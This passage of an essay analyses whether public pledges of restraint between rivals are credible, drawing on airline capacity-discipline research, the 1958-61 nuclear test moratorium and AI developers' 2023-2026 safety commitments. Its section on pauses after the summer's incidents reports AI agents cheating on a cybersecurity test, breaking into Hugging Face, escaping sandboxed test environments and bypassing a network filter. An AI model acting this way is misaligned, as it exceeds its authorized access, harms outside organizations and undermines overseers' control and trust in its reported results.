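Organizations have an advantage over individual volunteers because they find it harder to hide a plan to cheat. A developer that planned to race despite a public pledge would need the help of many employees, some of whom have signed a petition for the opposite policy. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed partly because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Something is common knowledge when everybody knows it, knows that the others know it,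 and so on. Alice lacked this kind of knowledge when she wondered whether Bob trusted her. The petition could supply some of it among the people who build the systems, though it commits none of their employers to slowing down.

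## Public statements by rival airlines and nuclear powers

Companies and governments publicly promised their rivals restraint long before AI developers did. For years, executives of large US airlines told investors, with their competitors listening, that they would hold back on adding seats. From 1958 to 1961, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons after making separate, nonbinding declarations. In both cases, the speakers represented organizations and had far more at stake than a few pesetas.

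### The airlines' talk of "capacity discipline"

Companies listed on US stock exchanges usually hold quarterly earnings calls, in which executives discuss results and plans with analysts and reporters. Competitors can listen too. On an April 2010 call, according to the website ProMarket, United's chief executive, Glenn Tilton, said the industry could fully recover only through "capacity discipline", meaning restraint in the number of seats and flights offered.

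Alaska Airlines had come closer to making an offer in 2008. Its management said it would start cutting capacity, see what competitors did, and reverse the cuts if it was losing ground. This closely resembles the invitation to collude that Farrell and Rabin thought might work even though it is not self-signaling.

In *Coordinated Capacity Reductions and Public Communication in the Airline Industry*, Aryal, Ciliberto and Leyden (2021) tested whether airlines' public talk about capacity preceded cuts. They matched transcripts of 11 airlines' earnings calls from late 2002 to 2016 with the number of seats each airline offered every month between each pair of airports. They focused on seven "legacy" carriers, the older network airlines, because low-cost airlines rarely raised the subject.

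Three researchers counted an earnings call as discussing capacity discipline if an executive used the phrase. Because executives also expressed the idea in other words, the researchers used software to find 248 transcripts that mentioned capacity together with demand or GDP. They read them all and counted the 105 that all three judged relevant. By this standard, legacy carriers discussed capacity discipline in 41 per cent of their calls.

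The study counted legacy carriers as communicating on a route if at least two of them served it and all of those had discussed capacity discipline in their latest calls. When they communicated, airlines offered 2.02 per cent fewer seats on average. Capacity changed by an average of 3.67 per cent on routes where legacy carriers could have communicated but did not. Fares were about 0.6 per cent higher when carriers communicated, though that estimate is less certain.

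### Whether falling demand explains the cuts

A recession could make every airline talk about discipline and cut seats, without any coordination. Aryal and colleagues deal with this by comparing routes served by the same airline in the same quarter. Anything that makes an airline shrink its whole network, such as expensive fuel, affects both sides of the comparison and cancels out. They also allow for steady growth or decline at each airport.

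Their best evidence comes from cases in which only some of the airlines talked:

| Who had discussed capacity discipline | Difference in seats offered |
|---|---|
| Every legacy carrier on the route | −2.0% |
| Only the airline itself | +1.7% |
| All but one of the legacy carriers | −0.2% |
| Every legacy carrier except the airline itself | −0.1% |

The last two figures are indistinguishable from zero. If executives had only been telling investors about their own plans, seats should also have fallen when just one airline spoke and on routes where an airline had no competitors. Aryal and colleagues found no reduction in either case.

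Airlines that had said nothing themselves did not cut seats after hearing gloomy forecasts from all their rivals, as they should have if airlines had instead been exchanging honest forecasts of demand. The researchers also checked six other words executives used in similar contexts, including "slow" and "weakness". None predicted fewer seats, and the estimate for "capacity discipline" stayed close to 2 per cent.

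### Objections to the airline study

The airlines may have set their capacity before the executives spoke. The study links a call in mid-April to the seats offered from May to July, but Delta plans its capacity 7 to 18 months ahead, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2023) in a lawsuit over the same conduct. Aryal and colleagues reply that airlines can add or remove flights on some routes within weeks. If the airlines made most of their decisions before the call, the executives were in the same position as Charness's speakers who had already acted.

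The result also depends on how one defines a route. When Aryal and colleagues used pairs of cities instead of pairs of airports, the relationship disappeared. It returned when they excluded New York and Washington, which have three airports each.

One of the researchers' statistical checks supports their method less than they suggest. They tested whether the number of seats in one month was related to talk that would count only from the next month. A method normally passes this test when there is no such relationship, but they found a small but statistically significant one. They still regard the assumption behind their method as reasonable.

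The size of the estimate has also changed. Aryal, Ciliberto and Leyden's earlier draft, *Public Communication and Collusion in the Airline Industry* (2018), put the reduction at between 1.13 and 1.45 per cent, and their draft under the final title put it at 1.79 per cent. All these estimates are small reductions. The researchers warn against treating the results as proof of collusion, because airlines chose when to talk.

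### The lawsuit

Passengers sued American, Delta, Southwest and United in 2015, after reports that the US Department of Justice was investigating them. The department took no action. American settled for $45 million and Southwest for $15 million, both without admitting wrongdoing, according to Insurance Journal (2023). Delta and United denied any conspiracy and asked the judge to rule for them without a trial.

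They argued that the four airlines had not behaved alike. Between 2009 and 2015, Delta's domestic capacity grew by 7 per cent while United's fell by 6 per cent. In 2011 alone, the other three started competing services on 18 per cent of United's network. Delta also said that nobody had punished it for growing faster than the economy, whereas a cartel would have.

The passengers' expert replied that airlines can restrict the total supply of seats without all making the same cuts. By his figures, the four airlines' combined capacity fell 3.3 per cent while GDP grew 11.1 per cent and other airlines' capacity grew 33.7 per cent. The passengers also said that rivals and analysts pressed Delta in 2010 after a newspaper reported that it was bringing stored aircraft back from the desert. A Delta manager wrote in an email that the planes were replacements. So even a visible act could look like cheating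 when it may not have been.

In September 2023, Kollar-Kotelly ruled that the case could go to a jury. She wrote that the airlines had practiced capacity discipline "admittedly and openly" (quoted in Courthouse News), so the dispute was about whether they had agreed to do so. On that question, she ruled only that a jury could reasonably find for either side. In September 2025 she refused the airlines permission for an immediate appeal (MLex, *United, Delta denied quick appeal in US price-fixing case over domestic airfare*, 2025).

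### Why every airline wants its rivals to cut

The spillover condition clearly holds for airlines. When one airline removes seats, fares rise and some of its passengers look for another carrier, so its rivals gain whether or not they cut seats too. Doug Parker, who ran US Airways, described the reverse in July 2010, saying that if one airline adds planes, "it causes us all to lose money".

To illustrate the game this creates, suppose two airlines can each offer 3 or 4 units of seats, and each unit earns 12 minus the total number of units the two airlines offer.

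| | B offers 3 (cuts) | B offers 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A offers 3 (cuts) | 18, 18 | 15, 20 |
| A offers 4 | 20, 15 | 16, 16 |

Each airline earns more when the other cuts seats, whatever it does itself, but it also earns more by not cutting its own. Over a single quarter this is a prisoner's dilemma, so no promise should help. The passengers' expert likewise said that each airline, acting alone, had an incentive to add seats.

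Repetition changes the game if airlines can respond to each other. Suppose each airline either never cuts or cuts until it can respond to a rival that has not. Suppose also that it values profits a quarter from now at 90 per cent of profits today. How sure it must be of its rival then depends on how long a cheat goes unanswered:

| Quarters before the rival responds | Critical belief |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6% |
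| 4 | 36% |
| 6 | 79% |
| 7 or more | No belief is enough |

If the airlines respond to each other quickly, they are in a stag hunt. A little trust is then enough for them to cooperate, because an airline that trusts the wrong rival loses only 1 point for one quarter. If they respond slowly, they are back in the prisoner's dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh's model of AI developers gives a similar result for the lag between building a model and deploying it.

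US airlines could respond quickly. They publish their schedules about 330 days before departure. These schedules often change, but competitors can count the flights that leave. The airlines compete on many of the same routes year after year. They had few rivals to watch, since mergers had left four carriers with over 80 per cent of the domestic market by 2014. From late 2010, executives repeatedly said that capacity should grow no faster than GDP, which gave everyone a simple benchmark.

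Airlines still could not observe each other perfectly. They see each other's advertised fares but not what passengers pay, and they can fill seats with connecting passengers, which makes it harder to tell a weak market from a rival's cheating. Aryal and colleagues cite theoretical work by Yu Awaya and Vijay Krishna in which cheap talk helps in this situation because firms can compare what they observe with what their rivals say. On that account, talk supplements observation and would be of little use without it.

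### The nuclear test moratorium

The nuclear powers began with even less of an agreement than the airlines are accused of making. In March 1958, just after finishing a series of tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing but kept the right to resume if the United States and Britain continued. They continued, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in September. By then the two Western governments had offered to suspend their tests for a year, starting when talks opened in Geneva on 31 October.

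All three governments hurried to finish their tests before that date. The Soviet Union carried out 36 in 1958, the last on 3 November, a few days after the talks opened. President Eisenhower said that the late Soviet tests freed the United States from its offer, but that it would not resume testing for the time being. None of the three is known to have tested again for almost 34 months.

Each government described its promise in its own way, and the wording changed as the talks went on:

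| Government | Position by the end of 1959 | What would release it |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Would not be the first to resume | A test by the Western powers |
| Britain | Would not test while useful talks continued | Failure of the talks |
| United States | Already free to test, but would give notice first | Its own decision |

Only the Soviet promise depended directly on what the other side did. The American position was hardly a promise after December 1959, since it committed the government only to announcing any resumption of tests. None of the declarations covered France, which tested its first bomb in February 1960 and three more over the next 14 months. The Soviet government regarded France as part of the Western alliance and warned that French tests could not go unanswered. The three governments that made the declarations had never agreed on a common text, so they had no shared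 standard for deciding whether one of them had broken its promise.

Large tests in the atmosphere were easy to detect. In 1949, American aircraft found debris from the first Soviet bomb within a week, and instruments that measured pressure waves and tremors also picked up big explosions. Small underground explosions were much harder to distinguish from earthquakes. In the summer of 1958, experts from both sides proposed a worldwide network of about 180 monitoring posts, but American scientists soon concluded that it would miss more explosions than the experts had thought, and the governments never built it. During the moratorium, American laboratories secretly ran experiments with nuclear yields far too small for anyone abroad to detect. Their government did not count these experiments as weapons tests.

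Detection also did not cover preparations for tests. In July 1961, while the talks in Geneva were still going on, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told his weapons scientists that testing would resume in the autumn. Andrei Sakharov, one of the leading designers, objected, but Khrushchev overruled him. On 16 August, the US Air Force inactivated a unit that had supported its atmospheric tests.

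The Soviet Union announced at the end of August that it would resume testing, citing the French tests and the Berlin crisis. It began on 1 September and carried out at least 45 tests in about two months, including one of at least 50 megatons on 30 October, the largest man-made explosion ever. The United States learned of the breach at once and resumed underground testing on 15 September, but it was not ready for a new series of atmospheric tests until April 1962, nearly eight months after the breach.

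In August 1963, the three governments signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they could detect violations, but not underground. They had dropped a complete ban partly because they could not agree on how to verify one. The United States also set up a program to stay ready to resume atmospheric tests if the treaty failed. Such preparation lowers the critical belief by reducing the harm from misplaced trust. It also makes it easier for the prepared player to break the agreement, and its rival may notice this.

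### How far two cases can support a general claim

In both cases, rivals could see within weeks whether the others were keeping the main part of their promise, but the moratorium still broke down. Being able to see a breach is therefore not enough to prevent one. This is consistent with the laboratory results on observation, in which players who saw a partner's last action still often failed to coordinate with her. Neither case shows whether visibility is necessary, because rivals could observe each other in both.

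Neither case isolates the effect of the promises. The airlines might have learned to hold back just by watching each other's schedules, though the airline study does compare routes with and without public statements. The nuclear powers had reasons unrelated to trust to pause in late 1958, since they had just completed large series of tests. The moratorium happened only once, so nobody can say how long the three governments would have refrained from testing without their declarations.

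The cases are also included because they are well known, though for unusual reasons. Economists took an interest in the airlines' statements after investigators and lawyers did, and historians remember the moratorium partly for how it ended. Promises that rivals quietly ignored or quietly kept leave fewer traces. Two cases chosen this way can refute a universal claim, such as that public promises between rivals never accompany restraint or that visible restraint always lasts, but they cannot show how often unbonded pledges succeed.

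The airlines, the more encouraging case, may have coordinated to cut supply by about 2 per cent, which raised their profits at their customers' expense. Coordinating to slow down a technology would require a much larger sacrifice from AI developers and could raise the same antitrust concerns.

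## What AI developers pledged and what they did

AI developers have been making public safety promises since at least 2023, long enough to compare their promises with their conduct. These pledges help developers coordinate only if one developer's promise changes what another does. A company that already planned to do what it promised, or that pauses because its own system has just broken into somebody's servers, would have acted the same way whatever its rivals said, so its conduct is not evidence of coordination.

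### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, gave the Biden administration eight voluntary commitments. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised, for example, to test their models for dangerous abilities, to share information about risks with governments and each other, and to protect their model weights, the learned numbers that a thief could use to run the model. The White House set no penalty for breaking these promises and no procedure for checking them.

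In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check whether 16 companies had kept their commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the original wording, and gave a company a point each time its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the question asked. The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 per cent and Apple lowest at 13 per cent. The six top scorers, each with at least 60 per cent, were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association.

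That 53 per cent isn't comparable with the 94 per cent of promises that speakers kept in Barcelona. A company that did everything it had promised but published nothing would have scored zero, so a rival would learn more from the scores about companies' openness than about whether they kept their promises. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. But companies have good reason not to publish security details that could help thieves, and this commitment hardly suited signatories that mostly don't develop models. Some scores may also be too high, because Wang and colleagues relied on what companies chose to disclose.

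The July version of the commitments covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a signatory that never built one could ignore most of it without violating it. In September, the White House changed the standard to models more powerful than each company's own best model.

Nobody has shown that the commitments changed what companies did. For MIT Technology Review's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024), Rishi Bommasani, who later co-wrote the scoring study, reviewed the first signatories' accounts of their progress. He could not tell whether they would have taken the same measures without the commitments. After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked all 16 companies whether they would keep their promises (*Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*). Only some explicitly said yes, and Anthropic and Microsoft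 declined to comment.

Putting a number in a promise doesn't necessarily make it easier to check. In 2023, OpenAI promised to spend a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then on research into controlling superhuman AI. Jan Leike, who had helped lead that research, later claimed that the company had broken the promise. Altman responded by reaffirming a pledge to devote at least 20 per cent of OpenAI's computing resources to safety, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. "Safety" can cover much more than one team's research, so OpenAI could keep the restated promise while breaking the original.

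### The Seoul commitments of 2024

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. These documents were to explain how the companies would test models for severe risks and what they would do about those risks. Four more companies joined the agreement later.

By December 2025, 12 companies had published frontier AI safety policies, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their first policies before the Seoul summit, so the commitments made there cannot have prompted them. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published theirs in early February 2025, as the deadline set by the commitments arrived, though xAI's was a draft.

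This rush is the best sign in the early record that a joint pledge can affect what companies do, or at least when they do it. However, this pledge was unusually easy to check, because each company had to produce a document by a fixed date. A government was also hosting a public event at which a missing document might be embarrassing. Writing a framework is also a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model.

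The frameworks differ on when a company would stop releasing or developing a model. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the 12 and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six companies had both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Amazon and xAI, for instance, gave conditions for not releasing a model but none for stopping its development.

### Safeguards that depend on what rivals do

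OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous capabilities into levels. Under the second version, from April 2025, OpenAI does not release a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A model with "Critical" capability needs safeguards even during development.

OpenAI also reserved the right to relax these requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It set itself these conditions:

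- It must rigorously confirm that the other developer has done so.
- It must judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must publicly acknowledge the change.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

In the stag hunt, this amounts to a promise to restrain until somebody else races. A rival has more reason to believe it than an unconditional promise to restrain, because a developer with Aumann's payoffs would rather race than restrain alone. If every developer adopted and kept the same clause, none could start a race to the bottom, since each would have to wait for another to go first. A single developer without such a clause could release all the others from their promises by racing, though they would still have to keep their safeguards somewhat stronger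 than its own. OpenAI also decides for itself whether it has met the conditions.

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has changed more. Version 2.2, current in 2025, committed the company to stop development if dangerous capabilities arrived before adequate safeguards were in place. It too had an exception. If another developer was passing a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, but it would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

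Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the general pledge to pause. Anthropic would now delay development only if it had a significant lead over its competitors and judged the risk of catastrophe significant.

A developer with a long lead can use part of it for safety work without losing its place, so it does much better than the 0 that Aumann's table gives a developer that restrains itself alone. In a close race, neither leading developer has a significant lead, so the new condition requires no delay from either, however dangerous their models become. Yet close races are where Fudenberg and Koh's model makes a joint slowdown possible. Anthropic's change was at least candid, since rivals had good reason to doubt a promise to stop alone in a close race.

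### The Future of Life Institute's grades

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds. Its reviewers called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories. They relied mainly on public policies, research and disclosures, and on a survey that five companies completed. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades. None of the three had answered the survey, which may have lowered their grades.

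The grades depend on the judgment of reviewers, and Axios notes that several reviewers share the institute's concerns about advanced AI. Mistral objected that the method penalizes companies whose models anyone can download and modify. The finding about pauses is more reliable than the grades because anyone can check it by comparing successive versions of a company's framework.

Four rivals loosened the same kind of promise, and they may have been reacting to one another. For example, OpenAI's clause about rivals was public ten months before Anthropic dropped its general pause pledge. But the companies also faced the same technical progress and the same investors, and either could have led each company to loosen its promise independently.

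### The employees' statement

The employees' petition, *Pacing the Frontier*, also appeared in July 2026. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed it as companies, according to Zvi Mowshowitz.

The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the statement asks only for the ability to slow down if necessary. Nobody who signed it promised to slow down, and the signatories disagreed even about that request. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools for slowing down should take and hoped they would not become excessive. A company that endorses the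 statement can carry on as before until the tools exist, so rivals learn little about its intentions from the endorsement.

### Pauses after the summer's incidents

Developers stopped some of their work in the summer and autumn. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the AI model hosting company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic disclosed that its models had escaped from supposedly sealed test environments and entered outside organizations' systems.

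| Developer | What it stopped | When it became public | What had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Training intended for deployment, for two weeks | 18 August | Breach of Hugging Face in July |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run, until 28 August | 18 August | The same breach |
| Anthropic | External cybersecurity evaluations, and riskier training environments for several weeks | 31 August | Its models' intrusions, disclosed in July |
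| OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models | By 25 September | Further misbehavior by its agents |
| OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | Internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope |

The August pauses followed the companies' own failures and came before Amodei's essay and Altman's reply, so those pledges cannot have caused them.

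The September pause is harder to interpret because Altman had endorsed a slower pace less than two weeks earlier. News agencies disagree about what caused it. The Press Trust of India, drawing on OpenAI's report, traced it to 20 September, when an agent in training bypassed a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press tied it to summer incidents in which agents had probed US government sites. Both explanations involve OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI did not ask any rival to stop first, and it said it would resume training when it was confident in its additional safeguards. Altman's pledge may have made the pause easier to announce, but OpenAI had already paused once without it.

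OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some training in August without a promise from anybody else, which is also relevant to the claim that slowing down alone would be too damaging for any company. For a partial pause of a few weeks, the payoff for pausing alone must have been better than the 0 in Aumann's table, or at least better than what the companies expected from continuing to train after an embarrassing breach. This might well not hold for a slowdown lasting a year.

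### Nine hours on 12 September

Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports when each chief executive spoke, in US Eastern time. Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. An hour later Elon Musk, who runs xAI's successor SpaceXAI, quoted it on X and added "Dario is right." Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier". Hassabis wrote at 7 p.m. that the essay pointed in the right direction but that the details needed working through.

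Only Amodei and Altman committed their companies to embedded evaluators, who in Amodei's plan would have offices, access badges and company laptops. Musk and Hassabis endorsed the direction without saying what their own companies would do. Three days later Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat. He was the chief executive least supportive of a collective slowdown, but unlike Musk he cited a specific example of restraint, pointing out that Meta had already delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

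Here one developer's pledge clearly prompted another. Altman answered Amodei within hours, and his "we will do the same" makes sense only as a reply to Amodei's promise. But both men also faced the same outside pressure. Congressional elections were 51 days away, legislators were asking to stay in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid harsher rules. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government and said that if they didn't, their statements were a bid to capture regulators.

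Some of what looked like a response to Amodei was already under way. In an interview the day before Amodei's essay appeared, Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also discussing an industry body to test advanced models before release. Those talks began before Amodei's essay and were prompted by one that Hassabis published in July, according to CNN reporting cited in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). If that account is right, one developer's public proposal brought its rivals into talks, which is more than most pledges in this record achieved, although it had not yet led them to restrain anything.

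Amodei also wrote that any slowdown within democracies could not exceed the lead that American companies have over authoritarian countries, above all China. The lead condition in Anthropic's policy rests on the same reasoning, but concerns commercial rivals instead of China.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), they promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight, including internal controls and scrutiny by company boards, and reports that the White House was considering making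 the arrangement binding.

The accord brought in Meta and Nvidia, whose chief executives had not joined the statements of 12 September. But its promise about evaluators is weaker than Amodei's and Altman's because it doesn't require employee-like access. Anthropic and OpenAI could arguably have met it with arrangements they already had. METR's *Featured Research* lists a review of an Anthropic risk report from October 2025 and a test of Anthropic's internal monitoring from March 2026. OpenAI had published an account of how outside experts test its models and review its methods.

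### Whether the evaluators arrived

On 15 October, 33 days after Amodei's pledge, Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents this as following from both the pledge and the accord.

Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A source said Anthropic had since become more open, so it probably would not have chosen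 these terms at the start.

Anthropic gives METR more freedom than its other evaluators. The company has three tiers of access, and METR is in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest, where evaluators investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish.

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture, the consulting firm Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, also has a commercial partnership with Anthropic, which will fund the work directly. In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers and organization leaders had already called for evaluators to have no other significant business with the companies they assess. They also wanted evaluators to have editorial control, protection from retaliation and the same access as a highly privileged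 employee.

METR published its first findings under the new arrangement on 5 November, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers."

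That fear is reasonable, but it makes it harder to use evaluators to build trust between rivals. Anthropic most wants to hide the details from the developers who most need to verify its conduct. Those developers have to rely on METR's judgment, and METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### OpenAI's version of the same promise

OpenAI reached its agreements 65 days after Altman's post. In October, it had fired three safety employees, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it was finalizing contracts with outside assessors.

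The four contracts it announced on 16 November differ a good deal from METR's arrangement at Anthropic:

| Evaluator | What it examines at OpenAI | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, over four months | Must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with staff it has not approved |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and reward | Narrower than METR's own proposal; a second assessment still under negotiation |
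| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behavior, over six weeks | Cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, thought the contracts fell short of Altman's promise. She said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four evaluators seemed to have permission to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of evaluators but noted that none would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which he considers an embedded evaluator's primary job.

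Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes similar criticisms, though the magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI. Tomek Korbak, one of the fired employees, called Altman's post "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. Korbak has an obvious grievance, but he was also OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach.

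OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Evaluators can ask to speak to more employees and can use a procedure to confirm what they learn informally. Apollo can publish its conclusions and say so if OpenAI refuses to confirm something. These terms give outsiders more than they had in August, when the investigators of the Hugging Face breach spent six days on site.

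I think the November contracts fall clearly short of employee-like access, since an employee who needed clearance to talk to most colleagues and could not use Slack would get little done. But Altman set no date, and OpenAI calls this a first phase. The company can therefore still say that the rest is coming, which makes it very hard to establish that the promise has been broken.

Hassabis, Musk and Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, had also supported the idea of embedded evaluators. Press coverage through November mentions such evaluators only at Anthropic and OpenAI. Another developer may have brought in evaluators without publicizing it, but that would do little to reassure its rivals.

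### What caused OpenAI to act

Amodei's pledge plausibly shaped what OpenAI did, since Altman adopted his idea of embedding on the day Amodei proposed it. But OpenAI might have acted without it, because the Hugging Face breach had already brought METR into the company in August. OpenAI's November announcement linked the assessments to the White House accord and, as Mowshowitz points out, left out Altman's pledge. The announcement said only that the assessments "support" OpenAI's commitments, so ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* goes too far in reading the reference to the accord as an admission that political pressure forced OpenAI to act. Still, California sued the company that same week, and it had good reason to want outside reviewers.

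Mikita Balesni, one of the fired employees, gave an account that suggests the pledge settled little inside OpenAI. He says that during his last week there, he saw outside auditors bargaining for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why they were negotiating when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and he says nobody had a good answer. Balesni is on one side of a dispute, but his account is consistent with the terms OpenAI later announced.

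Researchers cannot separate these causes by comparing companies, as they tried to do for the airlines by comparing routes. Only a few companies build frontier models, and they all heard the September pledges within hours, knew about the same breaches and faced the same Congress. Meta is the closest to a comparison case, because Zuckerberg declined to call for a slowdown but reported that his company had delayed a model. But Meta is only one company, and it also signed the accord two weeks later, so researchers cannot infer from it what the others would have done without their pledges.

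The promise to slow down is even harder to check than the promise to admit evaluators. In remarks the Los Angeles Times reported, Altman wrote that AI progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". To show that OpenAI had broken that promise, someone would have to know how fast the company would have moved without the promise, which even OpenAI may not know.

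## Legal, financial and reputational costs of breaking a pledge

Altman named no penalty for breaking his promise that AI progress would be slower than it otherwise could be, but a company that breaks its word may still face legal penalties or lose staff or customers. Such losses make a pledge more believable only if they are large compared with what the company would gain by deceiving its rivals.

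### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose a developer with Aumann's payoffs loses *f* points if it pledges restraint and then races. A developer that plans to race gains at most 1 point by deceiving its rival (8 instead of 7), so any *f* above 1 removes the reason to pledge falsely. Only developers that meant to restrain themselves would then pledge, so their rivals could believe them.

Like a deposit, the penalty also makes racing less attractive to a developer that has already pledged. It reduces the average payoff from racing by *f*, which lowers the critical belief from 7/8 to (7 − *f*)/8. A penalty just above 1 lowers the critical belief only to about 75 per cent, but such a penalty is enough if it stops would-be racers from pledging.

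A fine for every breach may also deter honest developers from pledging. A developer that pledged in good faith but later came to expect its rival to race would have to pay the fine or restrain alone. The fine could instead apply only if the rival had restrained, or the developer that raced could pay the same sum to that rival as compensation. The table shows the critical belief under each rule.

| Points lost | Fine for every breach | Fine only if the rival restrained | Compensation to a rival that restrained |
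|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| 1 | 75% | 78% | 75% |
| 3 | 50% | 64% | 50% |
| 7 | 0% | 47% | 0% |

All three rules deter false pledges equally well, because each leaves a liar that fools its rival with 8 − *f*. Compensation has the advantage of also protecting the developer that kept its word. If the compensation is 7 points, a developer left restraining alone gets as much as it would in an open race, and nobody pays anything if both race.

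A prisoner's dilemma requires a heavier penalty. In Charness's version, a player who betrays a cooperative partner gets 120 instead of 90, so the fine must be at least 30 for mutual cooperation to be an equilibrium. To deter false promises, the fine must exceed 50, because a player who would otherwise face mutual defection gets 120 instead of 70 by lying successfully. A fine of 40 would turn the dilemma into a stag hunt with the flaw that Aumann identified. Players would want to keep a promise that their partner believed, but those who planned to defect would still gain 10 by making such a promise.

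These figures assume that every breach is discovered and punished. If only one in ten is, the fine must be ten times as large.

### When deceiving a rival pays well

A small penalty is enough to deter a false pledge in Aumann's game because a racing developer gains only 1 point from its rival's restraint. The gain could be much larger in AI. In Fudenberg and Koh's example with fixed speeds, a fine of 0.017 would make joint pacing an equilibrium. But a successful lie raises a racing firm's payoff from 0.345 to 0.417, so the fine would have to exceed 0.072, about a fifth of the firm's payoff in an open race, to deter lying. A developer that expected to stay ahead permanently once it automated AI research could gain far more from a lie.

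A penalty must also be large enough to deter a company as it grows. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One method is "tying hands", which means raising the cost of breaking a commitment later. They argue that this cost must exceed what even an aggressive government would gain from breaking the commitment. Otherwise such a government could feign restraint until it had the advantage and then break its commitment.

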